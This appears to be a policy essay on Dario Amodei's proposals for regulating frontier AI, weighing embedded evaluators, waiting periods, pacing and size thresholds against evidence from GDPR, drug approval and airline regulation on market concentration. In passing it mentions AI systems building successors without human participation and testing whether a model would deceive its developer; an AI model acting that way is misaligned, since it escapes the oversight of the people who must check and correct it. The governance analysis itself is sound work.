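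His November essay proposes that the duties start earlier. Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it in-house, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports, and regulators could stop the training or the in-house use. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work in the meantime. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human participation, and the wait would give human researchers time to study the new model.

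The last proposal is pacing. Amodei wants an agency to set levels of capability, rather than cap computing power, and to be able to halt the training or deployment of a model that passes a level without safety and security to match. He gives no figures for the levels. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees this as the trouble with pacing in general, since no one has settled what it means in practice or how to enforce it.

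All this would apply to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). States could go further than the federal law in most areas. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, which answers Sacks and Erickson's complaint that the labs want official approval in place of liability. Amodei also wants the rules paired with controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad. He argues that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, but his package would restrain Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as Anthropic.

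### Whether the leader or the follower pays more

A risk assessment costs about the same for any frontier model, so among the companies the law covers, the one with the least revenue spends the largest share of it on compliance. Labs that take the assessment seriously also spend more than those that don't. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined lab couldn't game, and points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one of its own. A duty that costs careful companies more than careless ones is a bad one, but it doesn't favour the leader as such.

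Mandatory testing is harder on the leader in one respect. Its models are the first to show a new capability, so evaluators have to invent the tests and officials have no earlier case to go by. When a follower reaches the same capability six months later, the tests already exist. But delay also harms companies with a single product, and which effect is larger depends on how long reviews take. No country has yet run mandatory testing of frontier models long enough to show how long that is.

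Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Any company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to host six embedded evaluators. The larger concern is that secrets could leak, since evaluators may also work for other labs, and the leading lab usually has more secrets worth taking. Il Foglio's charge that a mandate would raise rivals' costs looks weak at this scale, though it would look stronger if the law required teams as large as those that bank regulators place in big banks.

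The waiting period can be put into a formula. Suppose the wait lasts W days and the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one. The lab then loses

L = W × (1 − 1/g)

days of progress with each new model. If the wait is 90 days and the new model speeds up research by half, the loss is 30 days. That is a lot when, as Amodei acknowledges, only a few months usually separate the American labs. The lab whose models help most with research loses most, and that is probably the leader.

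Whether a follower also has to wait depends on what the law compares the new model with. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Under that wording, a follower that was only catching up would never have to wait. A law that compared each model with the same company's previous one would make a follower wait just as it made a big jump, which would protect the leader. The two laws would differ by a single phrase, and Anthropic's position on that phrase would be good evidence of its motives.

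Pacing also constrains the leader first, because the leader is first to reach each capability level and must stop there until its safeguards are good enough. The risk of entrenchment comes once the leader has passed. Everyone behind it must then meet the same standard, which becomes a barrier if the methods that satisfied the agency are trade secrets. Amodei hopes that safety techniques, once published, will spread to other companies. A statute could make this more likely by requiring publication as a condition of approval.

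Slowing the leader doesn't always help the follower catch up, because followers learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They train on the outputs of American models, for example, and reuse methods that American labs have already shown to work. If American labs held each new model back for six months, Chinese labs would start learning from it six months later, and the gap might stay the same. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research, however, would reduce the American lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that domestic pacing would slow China too.

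These estimates are about China, but American start-ups learn from the leading labs in some of the same ways. So Amodei's claim that slowing the frontier helps smaller competitors is plausible if a rule slows the leader's research, but doubtful if it only delays the leader's releases.

### Exempting small companies

A size threshold is the simplest way to spare small companies. The legislature applies the duties only to companies above a certain size, measured by revenue, for example. In the earlier example, the duty costs each covered lab $10 million a year. With a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, as in California and New York, the lab earning $50 million would pay nothing instead of 20% of its revenue. The lab earning $20 billion would still pay 0.05%.

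The burden shifts from newcomers to mid-sized companies. One that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue has to pay $10 million, or 2% of its revenue, 40 times the share paid by the lab with $20 billion in revenue. If it keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, it has to reach about $520 million before it is as well off as it was just under $500 million. Such a company might hold back sales for a while, or sell itself to a larger lab that already has compliance staff.

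Legislators can make the step smaller by phasing in the duties over a couple of years, or by funding testing through a levy proportional to revenue. A levy of 0.05% would take $10 million from the $20 billion lab and $250,000 from a company earning $500 million. Each company's own paperwork would still cost about the same regardless of its size.

A more serious weakness is that the exemption depends on size while the danger depends on capability. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if its owner earns only $20 million. Amodei's proposal to cover companies at or near the frontier has the same gap, because a model that regulators would have blocked in 2026 may be well behind the frontier two years later. Defenders can reply that by then officials will have studied the capability in the leading labs and had time to prepare. That reply is reasonable for cyberattacks,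 where companies can fix the flaws that a model finds, but weaker for biological weapons, where Amodei himself notes that attackers have a strong advantage. He has also suggested lighter tests for models behind the frontier, which would close part of the gap but restore some of the burden that the exemption removes.

Thresholds based on training compute also become outdated. Computing gets cheaper, so every year more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and a threshold that once covered only a few giants begins to cover smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the most common criticism of the compute trigger in California's SB 1047. An amendment to the bill added the condition that training the model must also have cost at least $100 million.

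Efficiency gains let dangerous models fall below the compute threshold. Ball estimates these gains at around 400% a year. Even if the operations needed for a given capability fell only to a quarter of the previous year's number each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which is below even the EU's stricter threshold of 10²⁵.

Training compute is also a shrinking part of what makes a system capable. Developers now train already trained models further to reason through problems in steps, and Ball notes that many thresholds would have missed the early reasoning models, although they were plainly at the frontier. The software around a model and the computing power used to run it also matter. Researchers are working on models that keep learning after release, which would have no finished training run to measure.

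### Regulating the company instead of the model

Because of these problems, Ball and his co-author, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, would regulate the developer. Their statute would cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power exceeded a set amount. Its duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only in-house, how it guards its algorithmic secrets, and its precautions against employees sabotaging safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change too quickly for separate rules on each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be.

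A threshold set in dollars doesn't start covering smaller firms when computing gets cheaper, and a company can't escape it by splitting its work among several models or by moving effort from training to later stages. The FRONTIER Act only partly takes this approach, because its tiers are based on revenue and spending but its coverage still depends on compute.

Spending, however, is also only a proxy. An unusually efficient team could build a dangerous model and stay below the threshold, and at a company like Google someone would have to decide which engineers' salaries count as AI research. The more important problem for the entrenchment argument is that a spending test covers well-funded newcomers before they have much revenue. That makes sense for safety, since they may be building very capable models, but they are also the companies that critics of entrenchment most want to protect. The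 $10 million duty would still be a small part of their spending.

### Private evaluators under a government licence

Ball's other design addresses the government's lack of expertise. The state would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each of which would write its own standards for what a careful developer does. A lab could opt in to the body it preferred. That body would check that the lab met its standards, and in return the lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. In June, Amodei mentioned a similar arrangement, called "regulatory markets", as an alternative to testing by a government agency. He would keep the competing evaluators, but he wants testing to be mandatory and labs to remain liable, rather than offering them legal protection for opting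 in.

Competition should make capture by a single incumbent harder, because a newcomer that thinks one body favours Anthropic can go to another. The bargain may still suit large labs better. Suppose certification costs $10 million a year and any lab has a 1% yearly chance that misuse of its models does $5 billion of damage. A lab rich enough to pay in full expects to lose $50 million a year without the protection, so it buys the certificate. A lab worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year and it stays out. The scheme is voluntary, but it will become a cost of entry if business customers come to insist on certified models.

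The better-known weakness is a race to the bottom, in which labs choose the most lenient body and the others relax their standards to keep up. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the period when Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As competition increased, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, with government as the overseer. But to notice when a private evaluator has become too lenient, a government agency needs much of the expertise that the proposal was supposed to let it do without.

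### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

All of these proposals depend on outsiders who will say that a model is unsafe when it is. The labs currently choose these outsiders, and nobody licenses them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it. The METR team has the widest access, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they cover. The team is kept separate from METR researchers working on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

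Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

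*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, mainly because METR has too few people, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. The essay argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), an opinion column, goes further, claiming that the outside auditors Amodei wants the law to rely on belong to a movement that Anthropic's investors and founders finance and control. Testing a claim that broad would require each evaluator's funding records.

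METR has responded by disclosing what it receives from labs and asking them to accept conditions. It has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though labs have given it free access to models. The day before Anthropic's announcement, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It has also published findings a lab might have preferred to keep quiet. According to Diario TI, which cites TechCrunch, METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because the company was using its own AI, and that Anthropic had withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. This shows that METR will complain in public, but also that a lab can still withhold much of the evidence.

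The charge about backers points to a gap in Anthropic's test of independence. A nonprofit evaluator could hold no Anthropic shares and take no money from the company, yet depend on donors who got rich from shares in it. The evaluator would then have a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to avoid findings that hurt the share price. Rules for auditors could cover this by requiring evaluators to disclose their large donors and those donors' holdings. Social ties are harder to regulate, because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked at the labs or alongside people who did, and a strict rule might leave hardly anyone eligible.

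The number of examiners matters as well as motives. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says six people amount to a pilot, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. Bank examiners also work for the state, and a bank can't dismiss them.

There was a similar argument about financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in the previous year and about $27 million from other services to Enron, so it risked losing more than the audit fee if it reported honestly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. The act also moved the choice of auditor from management to a committee of independent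 directors, required the partners in charge to rotate, and set up a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors. The consulting rule already matters for AI labs because one of Anthropic's evaluators is Accenture, which earns money by helping other companies adopt AI.

Credit rating agencies show the risk of letting a company choose its own reviewer. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a security and hire the most generous one. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board choose which agency would first rate a complex security, but the final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. The FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers has the same flaw, because a lab could still look for the most lenient verifier.

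The best evidence on a remedy comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was often above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor by lottery, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group reported far more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging whether a model would deceive its developer, and frontier AI has far fewer qualified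 evaluators to choose from. But a levy could fund the pool, and a government agency could assign evaluators even from a short list, without costing a small lab more than the present system does.

### Critics who want stronger rules

Some critics worry that Amodei's plan would restrain too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded within hours by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. His bill with Senator Sanders would go beyond a pause and outlaw superintelligent systems permanently. It would be hard to argue that a ban protects the leading labs, since it would forbid the product they are racing to build. A ban would also immediately raise the question of foreign developers, which is Amodei's main reason for rejecting a pause.

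Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Häggström compares Anthropic to someone driving through fog near a cliff, and says its 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment, and Amodei has said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

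The company has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A delay that a lab accepts alone is some evidence that it means what it says, because its competitors gain from it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's own documents show the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start and which research counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could check all of this, so the objection supports giving them the job.

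Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so approving models one at a time would let labs go on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their argument reverses the capture charge by describing dilution, in which a weak test replaces a stronger rule such as a ban. This is a stronger objection to Amodei's plan than the claim about start-ups, because the plan exempts start-ups but can't work without tests that detect the danger.

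Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for what it proposes. He says the only federal bill the company has backed, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only over imminent catastrophic harm. He proposes that someone write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

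## Whether safety rules concentrate markets

Drafting the strong bill that Bullock asks for would soon show what Anthropic is willing to accept, but it would take years to learn how such a law affects competition. Until then, older rules on privacy, medicines, employment and air travel provide evidence, though none resembles AI oversight in every respect.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent:

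HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among five firms scores 2,000. The 2010 US merger guidelines treated markets above 2,500 as highly concentrated. Because the index depends only on market shares, it can rise while every firm in the market shrinks.

### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Most websites hire outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors handle visitors' data.

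Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors 27,303 popular websites used. Their software visited each homepage up to 14 times between May and December 2018, simulating a user in France. One week after the GDPR compliance deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors, so the concentration index for the whole vendor market rose 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose 25%. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among all vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell.

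An index of 171 is still very low, although it counts websites rather than money and so understates Google's weight. By the end of 2018, the index for the whole market had returned to its starting level. Of the four largest vendor categories, only advertising was still more concentrated than before, by 6%, although some much smaller categories were too. Johnson and colleagues trust the first-week result more, because vendor use had been growing for years and would probably have kept growing without the law. They had only one scan from before the deadline and no control group, since the GDPR also covers foreign sites that target Europeans. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the effect may have faded because sites stopped worrying about enforcement. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), keeps the 15% and 17% figures.

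When websites chose which vendors to drop, they may have kept Google and other large ones because their products were better or because a well-known supplier looked like a smaller legal risk. A bank choosing a language model could likewise favor a well-known lab if it expects to share the blame for its supplier's mistakes. Exempting small labs from oversight wouldn't prevent this and might make it worse, because an exempt lab would have no audit to show the bank. The risk is greater under the EU AI Act than under California's SB 53, because the EU law also puts duties on companies that build products on someone else's model, while SB 53 binds only the developer.

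*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect, though on the number of products rather than on market shares. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. Roughly a third of all apps left the store around that time, but they had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so users lost little.

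The fall in new apps matters more for the entrenchment argument. Entry dropped by 47%, and the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a rule that raised costs would mostly deter the failures. Janßen and colleagues tested this by comparing the fall in entry with the fall in the usage share of each new cohort of apps. Usage share fell by 45%, almost as much as entry, so the missing apps would probably have been about as popular as the ones that did appear. This supports Eric Miller's worry about the small firm that would have become a large one.

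The causal claim is less secure. Among apps whose developers were in the EU, 42% left in the year after the law took effect. In six countries outside it, including India, Japan and Israel, the figure ranged from 38% to 50%. Either the law affected developers almost everywhere or something else made apps leave. The study favours the first explanation, partly because apps that asked for sensitive data were nearly twice as likely to leave within a quarter (30% against 16%) and because entry also fell on Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The estimate that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps is weaker, because it assumes that the law caused the whole fall in entry. This version of the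 paper had not been peer reviewed, and it reports one result inconsistently. The rise in usage per new app is 49% in the text, 63% in a table and "about a quarter" in a summary. The regression coefficient implies 63%.

The GDPR applies even to a student with a single free app, and fixed costs are hardest on developers that small, whereas frontier AI rules apply only to much larger developers. The app study is therefore evidence of what could happen if legislators removed the size thresholds or let them become outdated, but it is much weaker evidence about a law that covers ten companies.

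### Drug approval after 1962

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. After the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the agency's approval before selling it. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the older system, since a developer may release an AI model unless an official steps in, while the clearance regime the White House considered in May 2026 is closer to the newer one.

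Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the cost of compliance. He fitted a model to the years before 1962 and used it to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), by critics of the FDA, the model predicted 41 a year. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing out on effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

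His critics pointed out that counting new drugs gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation. They also argued that drug research was becoming harder for scientific reasons, and that thalidomide had made companies and doctors more careful everywhere. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate these causes in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules less. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, science and caution roughly tripled the American cost per drug, and regulation roughly doubled it again. A doubling is a large effect, but much smaller than the sixfold rise that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to regulation.

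The evidence on concentration came later than the evidence on innovation. Grabowski and Vernon noted in 1976 that small American firms had been giving up the search for new drugs. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Thomas used the British comparison again and found that the new rules had badly damaged research at the smallest American firms. The largest firms became only somewhat less productive, and their sales rose because fewer competing drugs reached the market. This is the closest historical match for what Sacks and R Street fear, because a safety rule with a real public purpose left the biggest companies better off.

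How much of this applies to AI depends on how much of a product's cost comes from satisfying the regulator. Clinical trials take years, and Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that they make up more than half of what a company spends directly on a new drug. Testing a frontier model takes weeks or months and costs a small fraction of what training it does. But a drug's patent lasts long enough to make up for some of the delay, while a model may have competitors within months. A clearance regime for AI could therefore repeat part of the drug industry's experience through delay, even if the tests were cheap.

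### French firms with 49 employees

Exempting small companies from a rule can give them a reason to stay small. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and meet several other duties. French tax records contain far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used these records to work out what the duties cost. In their model, a firm with n workers, a wage w and a manager of ability α earns

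α·f(n) − w·n with up to 49 workers, and

α·f(n) − τ·w·n − F with 50 or more,

where f(n) is what n workers produce under a manager of standard ability, F is a fixed cost and τ is a factor by which the rules raise the cost of each worker. The two kinds of cost leave different traces. Normally the number of firms falls smoothly with size, along a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A fixed cost would create a pile-up at 49 and a gap just above it, after which the line would recover. A cost per worker would lower the line permanently. The French data show a permanent drop, and Garicano and colleagues estimate τ at 1.023, which is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. That is a surprising result for duties that look mostly like fixed overheads, and it is a reason not to assume that every compliance cost weighs less on a bigger company.

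The study covered firms between 1995 and 2007, and its main results come from about 200,000 manufacturers. It estimated a loss of 3.4% of GDP, mostly because French wages don't adjust easily and the rules therefore cause unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%. Workers and large firms lost, while small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without paying for the duties. This is in one sense the opposite of entrenchment, although a productive firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid the rules never grows big enough to challenge the leaders.

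Some of those firms may not have stopped growing. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, examines whether firms misstate their headcount. In a summary, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, the Institut des politiques publiques (IPP) in Paris urges caution about studies that assume full compliance. IPP explains that the declared headcount stops at 49 because the legal headcount is hard to calculate and isn't public, and a firm risks little by getting it wrong. Garicano and colleagues checked their results against some forms of evasion, but if many firms reported 49 and kept growing, the damage to growth was smaller than they estimated.

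Training compute has the same weaknesses as the French headcount. It is hard to calculate, especially when a developer trains a model in several stages, and the public can't see it. A lab just above 10²⁶ operations would have a reason to leave some stages out of the count. Revenue is harder to disguise because accountants already audit it. The statistical method won't work for frontier AI because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, which is too few to produce a visible bulge near a threshold.

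### Airlines and generic drugs

Airline regulation in the United States is a documented case of rules keeping new companies out of a market. From 1938, a company that wanted to fly passengers between states needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board or its predecessor, and had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required the new service. Existing airlines could oppose the application at the hearing. A Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy found that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled service and granted none.

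Airlines that stayed within one state didn't need the board's certificate, but they did have to meet federal safety standards. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew between Los Angeles and San Francisco for roughly half of what the board's airlines charged for the slightly longer trip between Boston and Washington. Better weather and a busier route explain some of that difference. Still, the comparison suggests that airlines could start up and charge low fares under safety regulation, but not under the board's control of entry. After Congress removed the entry controls in 1978, dozens of new airlines appeared while the safety rules stayed in place. Many of them failed or merged, and the industry later became concentrated again even without entry controls.

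No AI rule now in force includes a test of whether the market needs another model. The proposed FRONTIER Act comes closest. For very large developers, it would have a licensed verifier weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. A model that only matches what customers can already buy adds little benefit, so a strict verifier could hold a developer that is catching up to a harder standard than the market leader. That developer could reply that its model also adds little risk, because anyone who wanted the dangerous capability could already get it elsewhere. The bill would pose less risk to competition if it required verifiers to measure benefits and risks against the same baseline.

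Safety regulation can also help new companies get started. After 1962, a company that wanted to sell a cheap copy of a newer drug often had to repeat the safety and effectiveness trials that the original had already passed. In 1984 Congress let generic makers show instead that their product delivered the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. Generics filled about 19% of American prescriptions that year and fill about 90% today. Generic makers needed the cheaper procedure, but they also needed FDA approval to be credible, because patients can't check a pill from an unfamiliar company themselves. Public confidence in generics fell after investigators found in 1989 that some makers had bribed FDA staff and others had faked test results.

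*Peltzman Revisited* reports that when a 2017 law lowered regulatory barriers for generic drug manufacturers, more of them entered the market and prices fell. It finds that easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, but that consumers gain more from the added competition than they lose from the reduced innovation.

An unknown AI lab, like an unknown drug maker, has trouble showing buyers that its product is safe. A hospital can't easily check a model's safety, but a trusted evaluator's approval could persuade it to buy from a lab other than OpenAI. A generic drug maker can rely on the original maker's trial results because both pills contain the same molecule. A smaller lab can't simply rely on the leading lab's results in this way, because two models with equal test scores may fail in different ways. It could still save part of the cost by reusing the leading lab's tests and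 published safeguards.

### The frontier market before binding rules

Binding duties for general-purpose models began in the EU in August 2025, so the preceding two years are the natural baseline. The market was concentrated but unstable in that period. In July 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published a survey of about 150 business decision-makers on which companies' models they paid to use. Menlo put Anthropic's share of the business market at 32%, OpenAI's at 25%, Google's at 20%, Meta's at 9% and DeepSeek's at 1%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index between roughly 2,100 and 2,300, depending on how the remaining 13% is divided. Menlo put OpenAI's share at the end of 2023 at half the market, which alone contributes 2,500 points. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, its sample is small, and its figures leave out consumers, most of whom used ChatGPT.

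Technical leadership changed hands more often. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all held first place between March 2024 and March 2025. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap in scores between the first and tenth models on the site had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. Chatbot Arena measures what people like, not dangerous capability, but the trend fits R Street's description of a contestable market better than Sacks's duopoly. The two leaders may have pulled away since then.

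A newcomer could catch the leaders, but only with a sum that very few founders can raise. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company raised about $12 billion in 2024. Its Grok 3 model reached first place less than two years after the company was founded.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones depend on the method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about a year in November 2024 and about three months in October 2025. The later estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks, so some of the drop may come from the change in method. Stanford's report found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one on Chatbot Arena fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Open-weight developers often train on the outputs of closed models, which can raise their scores on familiar tests more than their ability on new ones.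 Even so, open-weight models, the cheapest substitute for the leading labs' products, were improving before strict rules began. If they fall further behind after governments impose duties that a publisher of weights can't meet, that would be a warning sign that the rules are concentrating the market.

### Compliance costs and training costs

In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the chips and electricity used to train GPT-4 cost about $40 million, counting only the part of the chips' value that the training used up. That figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, and Altman has put the total above $100 million. Cottier and colleagues also found that hardware and energy costs for the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that pace, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Data centres cost far more to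 build. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion or more. A lab can, however, rent space instead of building its own.

The best-known estimates of the EU AI Act's costs cover a different part of the law, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these add between 5% and 9% to the cost of a system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, replied that a small company with €10 million in yearly turnover could pay up to €400,000. That is up to 4% of its turnover, which could be most of its profit. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels institute that had worked on the Commission's figures, objected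 that most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system, which many companies already have.

A newcomer that trains one model a year for $500 million would have to spend $50 million a year complying with the frontier rules before its costs rose by even 10%. That would pay for a staff of about 160 people at $300,000 each. A small team could produce the documents that California and New York require. An outside audit and a handful of embedded evaluators would add to the bill, but they seem unlikely to bring it near $50 million. If compliance cost $10 million, the figure used in the earlier examples, it would add 2% to the cost of the model. At Epoch's growth rate, the newcomer's next model, trained a year later, would cost $700 million more, 70 times the compliance bill.

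If a $500 million model can compete for only 12 months before something better replaces it, a mandatory three-month review leaves the lab nine months to earn the money back. That is like adding a third to the price of training. So far, no binding rule in Europe or the American states requires approval before release.

The comparison also depends on frontier models staying expensive. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that compute thresholds have kept regulation focused on large companies that can bear it. He argues that if progress stops depending on ever larger initial training runs, more and smaller developers may reach the frontier. The rules would then either miss them or burden companies that can't easily afford to comply. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a partial example. The company put the computing cost of the final training run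 at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, so a $10 million compliance cost would have nearly tripled the bill. But V3 used only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's compute threshold for its stricter tier. Large companies have kept spending more on computing since Caputo wrote, and for now a low-cost frontier lab is the exception.

### Evidence from the AI rules themselves

Companies have said that regulation made them withhold models, but it is hard to tell whether it did. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for its Llama 4 models in April 2025 still excluded companies and individuals based there. Both decisions came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, and Meta's main dispute with European regulators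 at the time was about training on users' posts, which falls under the GDPR. Meta was also campaigning against European regulation, so it had a reason to blame the rules. Withholding the open weights hurt European start-ups, which could not legally build on those models, while OpenAI and Google went on selling theirs in Europe.

The American and European frontier laws are too new to have shown their long-run effect on entry, and early results can mislead. In the vendor study, concentration rose within a week but returned to normal within seven months, while regulators weren't issuing fines. An early study of the AI laws could mislead in the opposite way, by finding no effect because nobody had yet enforced them.

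A sound test needs models or companies that the rules don't cover. The standard design compares changes in two groups:

effect = (C₁ − C₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

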